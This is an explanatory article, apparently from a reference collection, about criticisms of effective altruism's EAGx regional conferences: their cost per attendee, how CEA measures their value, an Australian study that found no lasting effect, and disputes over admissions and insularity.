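# Criticisms of EAGx conferences: cost, insularity and the turn toward AI safety

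## What are EAGx conferences, and who criticises them?

EAGx conferences are regional weekend conferences for people interested in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of helping others. Its members give to charities, choose careers and do research with that aim. They divide the work into cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, animal welfare, biosecurity or AI safety. Local teams organise the conferences, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the movement's main community-building organisation, funds and supports them. The name copies TEDx, the community-run offshoot of the TED talks.

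An EAGx usually lasts two or three days, with talks, workshops, meet-ups for people with shared interests, and a fair where organisations recruit. EAGxBerkeley drew between 550 and 600 people to a convention centre in Oakland, California, in December 2022. It had about 50 speakers, 110 sessions and 31 organisations at its fair.

Attendees spend much of the weekend in private meetings that they book beforehand. A week or two before the event, they get access to Swapcard, a conference app where they write profiles describing what they do, what they would like to discuss and what help they can offer. They search the other profiles, ask people to meet, and agree on a time and a place in the venue. CEA says it screens applicants because of these meetings, since it wants attendees to be useful to one another. CEA reported in *The best EA Global yet?* that people held around 12 one-to-one meetings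 each at the October 2021 London conference, which was part of its larger EA Global series.

### EAGx, EA Global and EA Summits

Many of the complaints about "EA conferences" concern EA Global, not EAGx. CEA staff run EA Global. They pick the speakers, decide on applications and produce the event, and people attend from all over the world. At an EAGx, the local team does those jobs. Arthur Malone, CEA's EAGx coordinator, aims for a paid team of four to six people who together work up to 1,500 hours on an event over four to eight months, with regular check-ins from CEA. Some organisers choose to work unpaid and put the money into the event. The local team is therefore mainly responsible for a lopsided speaker list, although CEA decides which teams to fund and reviews each budget.

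CEA is clear that EA Global is for people who know the movement's core ideas well and are acting on them, or about to. It has been less consistent about EAGx. Its main conference page describes a wider audience that includes people still exploring the ideas. *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025* (2025) described EAGx as primarily for people with a solid understanding of EA, while also welcoming experienced professionals from adjacent fields. *EA Global 2026* then recommended EAGx to people newer to effective altruism and those who support them. CEA advises people who are unsure whether to apply to do so anyway.

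| | EA Global | EAGx | EA Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | CEA's events team | Local team with CEA's support | Local team with light oversight from CEA |
| Who pays | CEA; attendees usually buy a ticket | CEA; most events have a free option and ask for donations | CEA, through a small grant |
| Who gets in | People already acting on EA ideas, from anywhere | People familiar with EA ideas, mostly from the region | Mostly newcomers, with little or no screening |
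| Typical size | Several hundred to over 1,000 | 200 to 600 | A little over 100 |

EA Summits are the newest and cheapest of these events. CEA tried the format in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa in 2024 and explained it in *Announcing EA Summits, a new CEA-supported local event series*. A Summit normally lasts a day and offers introductory talks and mentoring from experienced members. Malone gives rough costs of $10,000 to $30,000 for a Summit in 2024–25, compared with $70,000 to $280,000 for an EAGx. Attendees at CEA's bigger conferences name one-to-one meetings as the most valuable part, but CEA plays them down at Summits because it thinks two newcomers are less likely to help each other and may pass on misconceptions.

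Summits also let CEA test demand before it commits to a larger event. Strong turnout in Brazil and Nigeria led it to start planning full EAGx conferences in both countries. Interest in South Africa was weaker than CEA expected.

### What CEA wants from the events, and how it measures them

Recruitment is, at least officially, a by-product of EAGx. In the Summit announcement, CEA said the main purpose of both EA Global and EAGx is to speed up the work of people who already know the ideas. Sharing news from the cause areas and keeping up morale are secondary aims. In the discussion of *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, a study by organisers of EAGxAustralia, a member of CEA's events team said the events are meant to produce "concrete plan changes", such as a new role, opportunity or collaborator. CEA's best guess, they added, is that much of the value comes from just a few cases.

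If that guess is right, the conferences are hard for supporters and critics alike to judge. Suppose one attendee in a hundred moves into a job that matters a great deal. That would barely change a survey average, and a critic who met only the other ninety-nine would miss it. It is just as easy to overrate the conferences, because almost any large gathering produces a few good stories. In a hiring notice of April 2025, CEA cited the 2024 EA Survey, in which 12% of respondents called EAGx an important factor in their involvement and 19.2% named it as a source of valuable new personal connections. Those are respectable numbers, but they come from people who were still involved enough to answer a survey about effective altruism.

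CEA relies heavily on counting connections for routine evaluation. A connection is a person whom an attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour. Staff multiply the average number of new connections reported in the post-event survey by attendance. At EA Global London in 2021, about 900 people attended in person and reported an average of 10.24 new connections, while 630 attended online and reported 2.41. That gives roughly 9,200 connections in person and 1,500 online, which add up to the 10,700 that CEA announced.

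CEA expects this method to overcount, because keen attendees are more likely both to make connections and to fill in the survey. A high response rate reduces this bias. In London, 74% of in-person attendees responded, and one attendee recalled that the organisers had held dinner "for ransom" until people completed the survey.

Another attendee raised a deeper problem under the same post, which is that the measure captures quantity and ignores quality. Doubling the number of junior people looking for openings may well raise the total, but many of the extra meetings will be between junior people. CEA's events team replied that it basically agreed and was working on ways to count connections that cause something good to happen. Local organisers have tried asking attendees directly. In the *EAGxCambridge 2023 retrospective*, they estimated around 4,200 new connections, of which attendees rated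 some 1,700 as potentially impactful. The organisers warned, however, that people generally don't know how impactful a given connection is.

CEA's other standard measure is likelihood to recommend (LTR), which attendees score out of 10. EAGxBerkeley 2022 got 8.5, and high scores are normal across the series. SEADS, which analysed CEA's conference surveys from 2016 to 2020, used LTR to estimate an event's value. It found that people who gave higher scores to community-related activities also gave a higher LTR, but could not establish that one caused the other. LTR is better read as a measure of satisfaction, because people can recommend an event that didn't change what they do afterwards.

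### The present scale

CEA counted 2,866 attendees at EAGx or similar events in 2024 and 3,238 in 2025, a rise of about 13%, although CEA's table gives 20%. EA Global attendance rose from 2,294 to 2,943 over the same period. Summits grew fastest, from 409 people to 1,095, as their number rose from three to nine. These figures count each person once a year for each type of event, however many they attended. EAGx and Summits together come to about 4,300, short of the roughly 5,000 people CEA had hoped to welcome in 2025, though the comparison is inexact because some people attended more than one event.

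CEA lists online events separately in its figures. The last big one under the EAGx name, EAGxVirtual 2024, drew more than 1,000 people from over 75 countries, according to *Save the date EA Connect 2025* (2025). CEA followed it with EA Connect, an online conference under the EA Global name.

The programme that the critics are arguing about is growing. Malone announced EAGx conferences in Mexico City, Stockholm and Washington for spring 2026. *Upcoming conferences*, CEA's calendar for August to December, lists six more, in Berkeley, Singapore, India, Oxford, Berlin and Australasia. It also lists eight Summits, including ones in Santiago, Lusaka and Warsaw, and CEA has since added December Summits in Seattle, Boston and Bengaluru.

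### How the criticism arose

The arguments about money began when the movement had more of it than ever before. By early 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and intended to give nearly all of it away. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main funders of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had pledged billions more. Bankman-Fried's new Future Fund hoped to give out between $100 million and $1 billion that year.

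CEA expanded too. For 2022 it planned to hold three EA Globals, each with room for 800 to 1,000 people if possible, and to support at least six EAGx conferences. It had begun offering travel and accommodation grants, particularly for students, at EA Global London in 2021.

Some members were uneasy about the money. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* describes living for several years on about $12,000 a year and finding it "surreal" to be able to consider applying for five times that as a salary. In April 2022, a much-discussed Forum post on "free-spending EA" reported that people were asking whether a transatlantic flight to EA Global was a good use of charitable money, and that some of those who disliked the spending were committed members. The post also argued that when a movement gives a student free flights and retreats,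 the student has less reason to look hard at its claims.

The author still thought most of the spending was probably justified. One commenter went further, saying the movement's earlier reluctance to spend had looked like a sign that members didn't take their ideals seriously.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Open Philanthropy announced in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* that it was temporarily pausing most of its longtermist funding. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and its supporters often cite it as a reason to work on existential risk. Open Philanthropy expected no immediate change to its global health work.

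Conference budgets tightened in the years that followed, and CEA has cut the number of meals it serves, negotiated over audio-visual services, found cheaper venues and limited travel support. CEA reported in *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) that engagement with most of its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then recovered in 2025. A complaint from spring 2022 about lavish conferences may have been fair at the time but may not describe an EAGx in 2026 well.

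### The critics and their charges

Critics of effective altruism as a whole are now louder than critics of its conferences. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported on the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom". AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) noted accusations that the movement is cult-like and alarmist.

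Most criticism of EAGx conferences comes from within effective altruism. Some critics are attendees who doubt that the conferences are worth the money. Others work on global health or animal welfare and think the events leave too little room for their causes. A few are organisers. The clearest example is the EAGxAustralia survey, in which organisers compared their conference's attendees with a group who had not gone. The organisers found no significant change in behaviour or attitudes after six months, and published the result.

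Nearly all of the argument is on the Forum, in posts, comments and organisers' retrospectives. This evidence is lopsided because people with a grievance or a strong attachment write, while attendees who had a pleasant but forgettable weekend mostly don't. Organisers who hope to run another conference also have a reason to describe the last one kindly. However, CEA's staff answer critics by name in public, and they concede more than most event organisers would.

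The critics make three main charges. They say the conferences cost too much for what they achieve. They say the same people and ideas keep circulating, partly because organisers choose who may attend. And they say the events steer newcomers toward AI safety at the expense of global health and animal welfare, despite CEA's "principles-first" policy of building a community around EA's principles rather than one cause area.

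## Do EAGx conferences cost too much for what they achieve?

The best-known complaint about extravagance concerns EA Global. After the 2022 conference in San Francisco, an attendee listed what had seemed excessive: the security guards, the staff collecting empty cups, the endless wine and the piles of leftover sweatshirts. They worried about how this looked and its effect on the movement's values. They also argued that committed members probably pay for tickets with money they would otherwise donate, so even a conference that covered its costs could reduce donations to charity. Rosenfeld (2022) had already warned that April, in the much-discussed Forum post *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, that EA spending in general often looked "wasteful and self-serving".

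The San Francisco event cost $3.6 million, making it CEA's most expensive up to that point. A member of the EA Global team responded to the complaint. He said that CEA had to order the sweatshirts weeks before many people registered, that caterers usually charged only for the wine people drank, and that without guards, tourists from the park next door would have wandered in. His main defence was that the events were worth many times what they cost. One global health organisation valued its connections from EA Global and EAGx at $1.25 million or more, and someone at another organisation thought their new contacts from EAGxBoston were probably worth giving up $5 million in donations. These valuations were hypothetical, though, and came from the most satisfied attendees. The attendee who had complained asked how many of these people would have met online anyway. The staff member had no hard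 data, but was very confident that it was under half.

CEA was spending around $2,000 per person on EA Global. Another critic reckoned that the same amount would hire a pub in central London for an evening, with room for perhaps 100 people. That is $20 each, or 1% of the cost of a conference place, and the critic bet that guests would get more than 1% of the benefit.

Someone replied that connections might grow with the time available and with the square of the number of people. A pub evening has about a tenth of the networking time of a 1,000-person weekend and a tenth of the people, so on that model it would produce a thousandth of the connections for a thousandth of the cost, which is no better value. But a third commenter noted that people can fit only so many half-hour meetings into a day, however many others attend. If connections grow in proportion to attendance instead, the pub evening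 produces a hundredth of the connections for a thousandth of the cost, which makes it ten times better value.

CEA's events staff gave a better reason to prefer large events. They said that experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people but not to a small group, and that someone looking for a new job needs a wide choice of people to meet. They added that CEA could fund both large and small events.

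CEA attributes most of EA Global's cost to venues. It could find only about four in the Bay Area that suited 1,500 people, and large venues generally insist on their own caterers and a minimum spend. For Boston in 2023, it expected to pay $550,000 for three meals and a few snacks. These constraints are a weak defence of an EAGx budget, because venues for 200 to 600 people are much easier to find and universities often rent them out cheaply. But an EAGx also costs much less than EA Global, so the pub has less of an advantage over it.

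EA Summits are a closer alternative to EAGx conferences. The *EANZ Summit 2025 Retrospective* reports that New Zealand's summit cost about US$80 per attendee. That figure excludes organiser pay and attendees' travel subsidies, and the venue was free.

### What an EAGx costs

Published costs per attendee are hard to compare because some are gross and others are net of income from tickets and donations. Some reports also leave out travel support, including *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* (Hutton and Loughhead). *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (Herbert, 2026) doesn't specify what its figures include. *A reflection on EA Global London* (Harling, 2025) gives a net cost for EA Global.

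| Event | Cost per attendee | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| In-person EAGx, 2023, usual range | $300–900 | Gross, without CEA salaries and overheads |
| In-person EAGx, 2023 average | about $845 | Net |
| In-person EAGx, 2024 average | about $580 | Net |
| EAGxUtrecht 2024 | €586 | Not specified |
| EAGxAmsterdam 2025 | €387 | Not specified |
| EAGxAustralasia 2023, 2024, 2025 | A$577, A$655, A$683 | Without travel support |
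| EA Global, 2023 and 2024 averages | about $1,900 and $1,300 | Net |
| EA Global London 2025 | about $850 | Net |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile, because a net average should be lower than a gross one, yet $845 is near the top of the gross range. CEA probably counted more kinds of cost in the average. The fall from $845 to $580 is a safer guide to the trend. Higher income from attendees explains only a little of that fall. It rose from about 4% of EAGx costs to 9% over the same year, and adding it back gives gross averages of roughly $880 and $640.

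The rest came from spending less. CEA watched local budgets more closely and pushed teams to negotiate. The EAGxNordics team got 45% off its venue contract in 2024, which saved about $93,000. Teams also hire less audio-visual equipment now and ship a basic recording kit from one conference to the next. At EA Global, CEA dropped the Saturday and Sunday dinners, and it cut the venue and catering bill in London from $1.7 million in 2023 to $800,000 in 2024, though only about 100 fewer people attended.

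Attendees hardly seemed to mind the cuts. EAGx's average likelihood-to-recommend score was 8.9 in 2024, about the same as in the previous two years, and EA Global's rose. This is good news for CEA, but it also suggests that the people who complained about costs in 2022 had a point, since EAGx's cost per head fell by nearly a third with no visible drop in satisfaction.

Cost per head also depends heavily on how many people come. Amsterdam's figures imply a total of about €200,000 for 517 people, against about €223,000 for 380 at Utrecht the year before. If the Amsterdam team had spent as much as Utrecht's, the cost would still have fallen to about €431 a head, so more than three-quarters of the saving per head came from higher attendance. But Herbert reports that the areas for one-to-one meetings were too loud for meaningful conversation, partly because more people came than the team expected.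 Attendees still reported 10 new connections each, the same as at Utrecht.

In Australasia the reverse happened, with the cost per head rising by 18% in two years as attendance fell from 279 to 259 and then 242. The totals implied by the per-head costs barely moved, at about A$161,000, A$170,000 and A$165,000. Fodor and Sarre's *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023* supports the 2023 figure, showing an outlay of about A$160,000 for 279 people. The underlying rise was probably steeper, because the later organisers could reclaim sales tax. Loughhead and colleagues had first put the 2024 cost at A$749.50 a head. The venue also changed, from a university in 2023 to a commercial venue in 2025, which the 2025 team describes as more expensive.

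Travel grants can also raise the cost. Including them and subtracting ticket sales raised the cost of the 2023 Australian conference to A$200,000, or about A$717 a head.

Attendees pay only a small part of the cost. CEA gives two reasons for the subsidy: many of the people who gain most are students or between jobs, and experienced attendees, who often come mainly to help others, shouldn't have to pay to do so. One commenter on the EA Global budget said they felt nervous about accepting a subsidy without seeing the funder's reasoning. CEA has heard that some people it wants at EA Global don't apply because they doubt they are worth the expense. It tells them to trust its judgement, since it admits only people whose costs it is willing to cover.

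### EAGx against small retreats

The most detailed public basis for that judgement, at least for EAGx, is a comparison of EAGx events with small retreats by the head of CEA's Community Events Programme, who oversaw both EAGx and grants for the retreats. He surveyed attendees of five EAGx events and seven retreats from the second half of 2022, three to eight months afterwards, and received about 500 responses. He also asked organisers whether their events would have gone ahead without CEA. From their answers, he estimated that 16% of the value of the EAGx events would have existed anyway, compared with 35% for the retreats.

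| | Five EAGx events | Seven retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Total cost, including staff and organiser time | $3.14 million | $203,000 |
| Cost per attendee | $880 | $1,573 |
| New connections per attendee | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Cost per counterfactual connection | $152 | $310 |
| Cost per counterfactual "impactful" connection | $378 | $797 |
| Cost per counterfactual impact point | $1,219 | $1,711 |

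He used impact points to try to capture benefits that a count of connections misses. He read every written answer and gave 50 points for starting a project in an EA cause area and 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant at an EA organisation. He gave 10 for moving one's focus to such a cause, 5 for finding a collaborator, and 1 for meeting someone who inspired the attendee to take an opportunity or cause more seriously. He then reduced the score for any outcome that the attendee thought might have happened without the event.

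At $1,219 a point, a job costs about $24,000 in conference spending. So does an internship, since the scale treats them alike.

The author estimated that EAGx was between 1.4 and 2.1 times as cost-effective, with a best guess of 1.8. This is almost exactly the difference in cost per person, because people reported getting about as much from either kind of event. He was about 75% confident that EAGx was more cost-effective. His best guess fell to 1.5 if he assumed that all the events were equally likely to happen without CEA.

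All of this evidence comes from what attendees said about themselves, and only a minority of them replied. The scorer also worked for the programme that paid for the events. Because he had funded both kinds of event, a wish to see his work succeed would inflate both sets of scores and would not necessarily favour either. This possible bias is a bigger problem if someone uses the points to show that EAGx is worth $3 million.

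EAGxVirtual, an online conference that cost $50 to $80 per attendee, also lowers the EAGx average. If a quarter of the 3,568 attendees were online, the in-person events would have cost about $1,150 per attendee, and retreats would have cost about 1.4 times as much as that, rather than 1.8 times the EAGx average. The EAGx advantage in cost per connection would shrink less, because people made more connections in person than online.

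The retreats in CEA's comparison were also expensive. A commenter from EA Netherlands wrote that the most expensive of three retreats it had run cost €260 per person, excluding staff time. Attendees across its four retreats made an average of 4.6 connections, so each connection cost at most about €57 if the fourth retreat cost no more than the others. The equivalent for EAGx, before any counterfactual adjustment, is about $124. CEA's analyst agreed that the retreats he had used were at the costly end, because they were longer and some included travel grants. His comparison shows that EAGx was more cost-effective than the retreats CEA was funding, but a short, cheap retreat may well be more cost-effective than EAGx.

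The online event was even better value. Its attendees reported about half as many connections as people at in-person conferences, at roughly a tenth of the cost. CEA's staff have resisted concluding that online events are the better choice, and one of them suspected that these events rarely lead to big career changes. The points give some support to this, averaging 0.4 per person online and 1.1 in person. But that gap is much smaller than the gap in cost, so the online conference was still better value on a scale that gives new jobs heavy weight. CEA has since put more into the format, and *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that attendance at its virtual events rose from 1,230 in 2024 to 2,630 in 2025.

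### The Australian study that found no lasting change

James Fodor and Miles Tidmarsh, two of the organisers of EAGxAustralia 2023, distrusted surveys that ask people how much a conference helped them, because attendees who enjoyed the weekend tend to say it helped. They instead asked people what they had done recently and what they believed, without mentioning the conference, and asked again six months later.

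In the weeks before the September conference, 65 attendees completed the survey. A comparison group of 69 non-attendees, drawn mainly from the organisers' mailing list and EA Facebook groups, completed it in October and November. Between March and May 2024, 38 of the attendees and 40 of the non-attendees answered the follow-up. The questions covered donations, EA friends, events, views on eight cause areas, and how recently people had taken actions such as volunteering or applying for an EA job. Fodor and Tidmarsh compared the change among attendees with the change among non-attendees.

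The study found a significant difference between attendees and non-attendees on one of 20 measures, donations. Non-attendees' donations over six months fell by A$1,263 on average, while attendees' rose by A$43. The authors didn't believe this result, because many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June, and the first survey included those gifts while the second didn't. Without three large donors, the difference shrank to A$341 and was no longer significant. Both groups changed little on the other measures, and for most measures the authors could rule out effects larger than about 20%.

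The result on friendships should worry CEA most. The survey asked respondents how many people in the EA community they knew well enough to ask a favour of, which is very close to CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees started with an average of 12.9. In the usual post-event survey, people at the same conference reported an average of 7.31 new connections. If attendees had kept both their old and new connections, the average should have risen by more than half, but six months later it had not changed significantly. Some connections may have faded, and people are bad at estimating such numbers, but the result still casts doubt on the figure CEA uses most.

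The Centre for Effective Altruism's events team conceded that it often claims its events change behaviour and attitudes, but it didn't expect to change its strategy in response to the study. Its first objection was that the study was probably too small, and another commenter's calculation supports this. With about 40 people in each group, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales. It would have needed around 200 people in each group for an 80% chance.

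The groups also differed from the start, with attendees having more than twice as many EA friends and going to nearly twice as many EA events. One critic argued that people tend to attend when they are most involved, so some decline afterwards would be normal, and if their involvement holds steady, that could be a benefit of the conference. An author replied that a strong boost should still make the six months after a conference look better than the six months before. This is a reasonable answer if the boost fades quickly, but a boost that fades slowly would be hard to detect among people who attend every year.

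CEA's second objection was its usual one, that most of the value comes from a few large career changes. The authors accepted that their study could easily miss these. For example, one commenter said their first EAGx had put them on course for a career in community building.

CEA's surveys can't settle the question either, because only 5–10% of attendees reply when CEA writes to them three or four months after each event. If five of the 500 people at an EAGx changed careers because of it, and replies came in at random, CEA would most likely hear from none of the five. In practice, people with good news are probably more likely to reply, so a handful of reported successes could be a small fraction of the total or all of them.

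Fodor and Tidmarsh suggested taking about 60 borderline applicants, admitting half of them at random and following up both groups. This would be a fair test of whether conferences change ordinary behaviour, but the sample would be far too small to detect effects on rare events. If 1% of applicants would make a major career change anyway and a conference raised this to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than a year's worth of EAGx attendees. Borderline applicants also may not be the people who benefit most.

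Following people's careers without relying on surveys looks more practical. Li and colleagues already use public LinkedIn data to count people who took part in CEA's programmes in the previous three years and now hold what CEA considers a high-impact job. The total rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to 2,700 in 2025. They stress that this doesn't show CEA caused people to move into these jobs, because there is no comparison group. One of the Australian authors has proposed using people who won a place but didn't attend, pooled over several years of conferences. Some of them will have dropped out for reasons that also affect their careers, such as a new job, but they would resemble attendees far more closely than people on a mailing list do.

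An outside evaluator would help too. EA Netherlands has commissioned an independent qualitative evaluation of its impact, the first for a national EA organisation according to Herbert and mariekedev (2026) in *EA Netherlands*. Fodor and Tidmarsh cite a guideline of spending about 10% of a programme's budget on evaluation. Their study cost about A$10,000, including labour.

### What Amsterdam got for its money

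A conference's effect on donations is easier to value in dollars than its effect on careers. At EAGxAmsterdam 2025, 26 people pledged to give 10% of their income to effective charities and 31 took a trial pledge. Giving What We Can, the organisation that runs the pledges, estimated that they would lead to about $2.9 million in lifetime giving, including $436,000 that would not otherwise have been given. The conference cost about €200,000 (roughly $235,000 at the time). On these figures, each dollar spent produced about $1.86 in extra donations, not counting the value of any jobs or collaborations.

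The result depends on how much of the giving is new. Under Giving What We Can's adjustment, 15% of the total is due to the event. If the true share were half that, the pledges would no longer cover the cost. People may also give less than they pledged, and their donations would arrive over decades, whereas the organisers had to pay the venue straight away.

The calculation also leaves out the time of volunteers and attendees, and perhaps some travel and CEA staff costs. But it may overstate the cost by not subtracting ticket income, which could be substantial given that Herbert puts the price at around €120. It is also not obvious that the conference should get all the credit for the pledges, since Giving What We Can also works to win pledges and get people to keep them.

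Amsterdam is a favorable example because it set the EAGx record for pledges. EA Global London had around 1,400 attendees in 2024 and produced 12 full pledges and 23 trial pledges. At most conferences, career changes would have to justify much more of the cost, and CEA finds those hard to count.

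## Are the conferences closed to outsiders and outside ideas?

Critics who call effective altruism conferences an echo chamber can mean that organisers keep admitting the same people, or that attendees keep hearing the same opinions. Either can happen without the other. For example, a conference full of newcomers could still present only one view. Most of the public dispute has been about admissions, and most of that about EA Global.

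### How organisers judge applications

Local teams judge EAGx applications. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, they look mainly for people from the region who already know EA's core ideas and want to learn what to do with them. At EAGxBerkeley in 2022, the three organisers reviewed applications after training from CEA. They spent a few minutes on most applications and asked CEA for a second opinion on harder ones. They also welcomed recommendations from leaders of local EA groups, which probably helped people already in those groups. One organiser found the bar for admission less clear in practice than in training. Another wrote that it can be hard to "be a gatekeeper to further involvement in EA".

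CEA says in *EA Global admissions bar* that one reviewer reads each application and one or two more look at borderline cases. Applicants need to show that they understand EA ideas and that attending would help them, or people they support, act on those ideas. CEA may reject someone who mainly wants to meet like-minded people. Since 2024 it has asked for less knowledge of EA from people with long work experience, so a charity manager with 15 years in the job may get in when a student who knows as little about EA would not. Each EAGx sets its own bar, though CEA describes the criteria as similar.

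| Conference | Applications | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global 2022 | 5,988 | about 4,550 | 76% |
| EA Global 2023 | 4,036 | about 3,070 | 76% |
| EA Global 2024 | 3,460 | about 2,920 | 84% |
| EAGxBerkeley 2022 | 900 | 600 registered | 67% |
| EAGxAustralia 2023 | 361 | 317 | 88% |
| EAGxNigeria 2025 | 917 | 443 | 48% |

Berkeley's organisers report a 67% acceptance rate, but that figure matches registrations divided by applications. Some accepted applicants presumably never registered, so the true rate was probably higher.

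These rates are a poor measure of openness because they depend on who applies. A conference that scared off everyone except insiders could accept nearly all of its applicants. EA Global's rate rose between 2022 and 2024, but applications fell so much that CEA accepted over a third fewer people. Nigeria's first EAGx, in Abuja, had the lowest rate in the table because so many people applied. The team planned for 200 people, admitted more than twice that, and turned away the rest mainly for lack of room.

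### The argument for an open conference

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the movement, argued in 2022 that anyone who wants to attend EA Global should be able to. He pointed out that the latest conference had 1,500 attendees, while the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had 13,000.

He doubted that anyone can reliably spot promising people. He and the writer Kelsey Piper had once given career advice to a student group of young overachievers. In his early twenties he was teaching English in Japan for $20,000 a year, and Piper was on leave from college and babysitting for room and board. But people who had known Piper at Stanford replied that her promise was obvious at the time. Piper agreed, explaining that people could judge her by her blog posts even while she was failing out of college. Her example is a better argument against relying on CVs than against selecting people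 at all.

Alexander himself had also stopped applying, because he didn't want to take a place from a student who would get more out of it. When he mentioned this in a group of five, two others said they had done the same. CEA's lead for EA Global replied that accepted applicants weren't taking anyone's place. CEA hadn't turned anyone away from the 2022 San Francisco conference for lack of space, and the lead didn't expect it to do so for the next few. But in its acceptance email, CEA had asked people who couldn't come to free up their spot for another applicant, and on its admissions page it had given limited space as the most common reason for rejection. The lead said the wording was out of date and changed the email.

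Alexander's third argument was that if CEA selects people who fit its current picture of promise, it will miss the people who might change that picture. The conversation he remembered best from EA Global 2017 was with a recovering alcoholic who campaigned against social pressure to drink. A commenter wrote that, as a student, they had made two career choices partly to gain credibility in EA, which they wanted partly so they could keep getting into EA Global. They doubted that the choices had helped them much in other ways. If many people do this, selective admission could make attendees more alike without excluding anyone.

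CEA argues mainly that an admissions bar protects the conversations. Many useful meetings happen by chance at meals or between talks, and CEA fears that senior people will stop coming if too few chance meetings are worth their time. One regular attendee said that screening made them more willing to meet strangers, which would help junior people who get in. Alexander wasn't persuaded. He wrote that an expert on plant-based meat is already surrounded by AI researchers and epidemiologists and has to plan meetings carefully anyway. He suggested opening the conference but reserving the meeting app for the 1,500 most promising people. CEA thought that two visible tiers would hurt more feelings than the existing system.

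Alexander estimated the damage from rejection using numbers he admitted he had made up. He supposed that CEA turned away 1,000 people a year. If 5% left the movement in anger or discouragement, and another 5% drifted away but would have stayed had they attended, the movement would lose 100 people. CEA's figures imply about 1,440 rejected applications in 2022 and 540 in 2024, so at his percentages the loss would have fallen from about 144 people to 54. CEA believes rejection discourages people only slightly and worries more about those who never apply.

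That worry makes the present admissions bar harder to defend. A commenter on CEA's explanation of the bar asked why it didn't admit nearly everyone, since it already accepted 84% of applicants. CEA replied that an open conference would attract many more unsuitable applicants and might not attract enough of the good ones who currently stay away. CEA has never tested this by running a fully open conference, though it says its 2016 conference was closer to open and had various drawbacks. Publishing the acceptance rate was an easy first step, and at least one applicant who had been spending three hours or more on the form said they would now spend less.

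### How much of this applies to EAGx

CEA often recommends EAGx to people it rejects from EA Global. *How CEA approaches applications to our programs* says EAGx has broader admissions standards than EA Global and serves about twice as many people, although by 2025 its attendance was only about 10% higher. An applicant whom CEA turned down three times wrote *My personal story of rejection from EA Global*. A CEA staff member said she had told the applicant that EAGx would suit her better, but the applicant wasn't interested.

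EAGx is a good alternative to EA Global only for people who have one nearby. In 2022 one newcomer applied to EAGxBerlin and was told to try a conference closer to home. They then applied to EA Global in Washington and were told to try an EAGx, but the next one in their region was probably months away. CEA's head of EAGx at the time wanted about one conference per region each year, mostly for people from that region. A commenter objected that this would keep people at the edge of the movement's network from becoming better connected. EA Summits, which have light screening, now fill part of the gap.

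Alexander's worry about taking someone else's place is more realistic at an EAGx, where space can run out, as it did in Abuja. His complaint that organisers misjudge applicants' promise also applies, since local teams make quick decisions from short forms. But an Australian applicant in 2023 was unlikely to face either problem. *Report and Data for EAGxAustralia 2023* shows that the organisers turned down only 44 people.

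### Who comes to an EAGx

At EAGxAmsterdam 2025, 53% of attendees were at their first EAGx, according to Herbert. If attendance were steady from year to year, this would mean the average person goes to about two EAGx conferences in total. Amsterdam was growing, which raises the share of first-timers, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with a small group of regulars making up most of the attendance.

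People attending their first EAGx aren't necessarily new to effective altruism, since some may have attended EA Global or belonged to a local group for years. In Abuja, the organisers looked for Nigerians who had spent at least 20 hours on EA material or worked with an EA-aligned organisation. The conference did reach people who would have struggled to attend an EAGx elsewhere, and about three-quarters of those it accepted came from Nigeria. That makes the movement less concentrated in rich countries, but it doesn't show how many attendees came from outside the movement.

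Advertising should reach more of those people. Amsterdam received 906 applications, up from 570 for Utrecht the year before, and Herbert estimates that marketing caused between 20% and 50% of the increase, or roughly 70 to 170 applications. Judging by his own data, the number may be near the bottom of this range or below it. The Instagram campaign collected contact details from 709 people, but only 30 to 40 clicked through from the follow-up emails to the application page. In the feedback survey, about 2% of respondents said they had heard of the conference through Instagram ads and 3% through LinkedIn. These figures may understate the effect, since newer people may have been less likely to answer the survey, as Herbert notes, and some people may have seen an advert and applied later without clicking.

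Bringing in newcomers can also go wrong. Hutton and Loughhead know of at least one attendee at EAGxAustralasia 2025 who felt out of their depth and had a bad time, after the team took a chance on a last-minute application. Several other newcomers had a very good time. The organisers don't know where to set the bar for admission, but they expect to advertise slightly more widely in future. A third of registrants signed up for the conference's buddy scheme, which suggests that many wanted help finding their way around.

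There was some friction at Berkeley too. Some attendees felt condescended to or sensed elitism, while one complained that the others were "dumber" than at EA Global in San Francisco. Another spent much of the conference advising very junior students and often couldn't answer their questions. CEA's fear about wasted meetings therefore has some basis, but Berkeley still scored 4.4 out of 5 for how welcome people felt.

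Most people who apply to an EAGx conference get a place unless the venue is full, so the charge that EAGx admits only the same people is weak. Organisers do favour people who already know the ideas of effective altruism, though, and others may never apply because they assume they wouldn't get in.

### Whether disagreement gets a hearing

These figures can't show whether the conferences air disagreement, because a first-time attendee may agree with every speaker. A programme can also become inward-looking unintentionally. Berkeley's team started with a long list of possible speakers, gave priority to those nearby, and asked CEA for comments and more names. This saves money and time, but the easiest people to book are often those the organisers already know. One speaker said in 2022 that they were "basically touring the world giving more-or-less the same talk", because EA Global had cut back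 on talks and each EAGx reached only a fraction of the movement.

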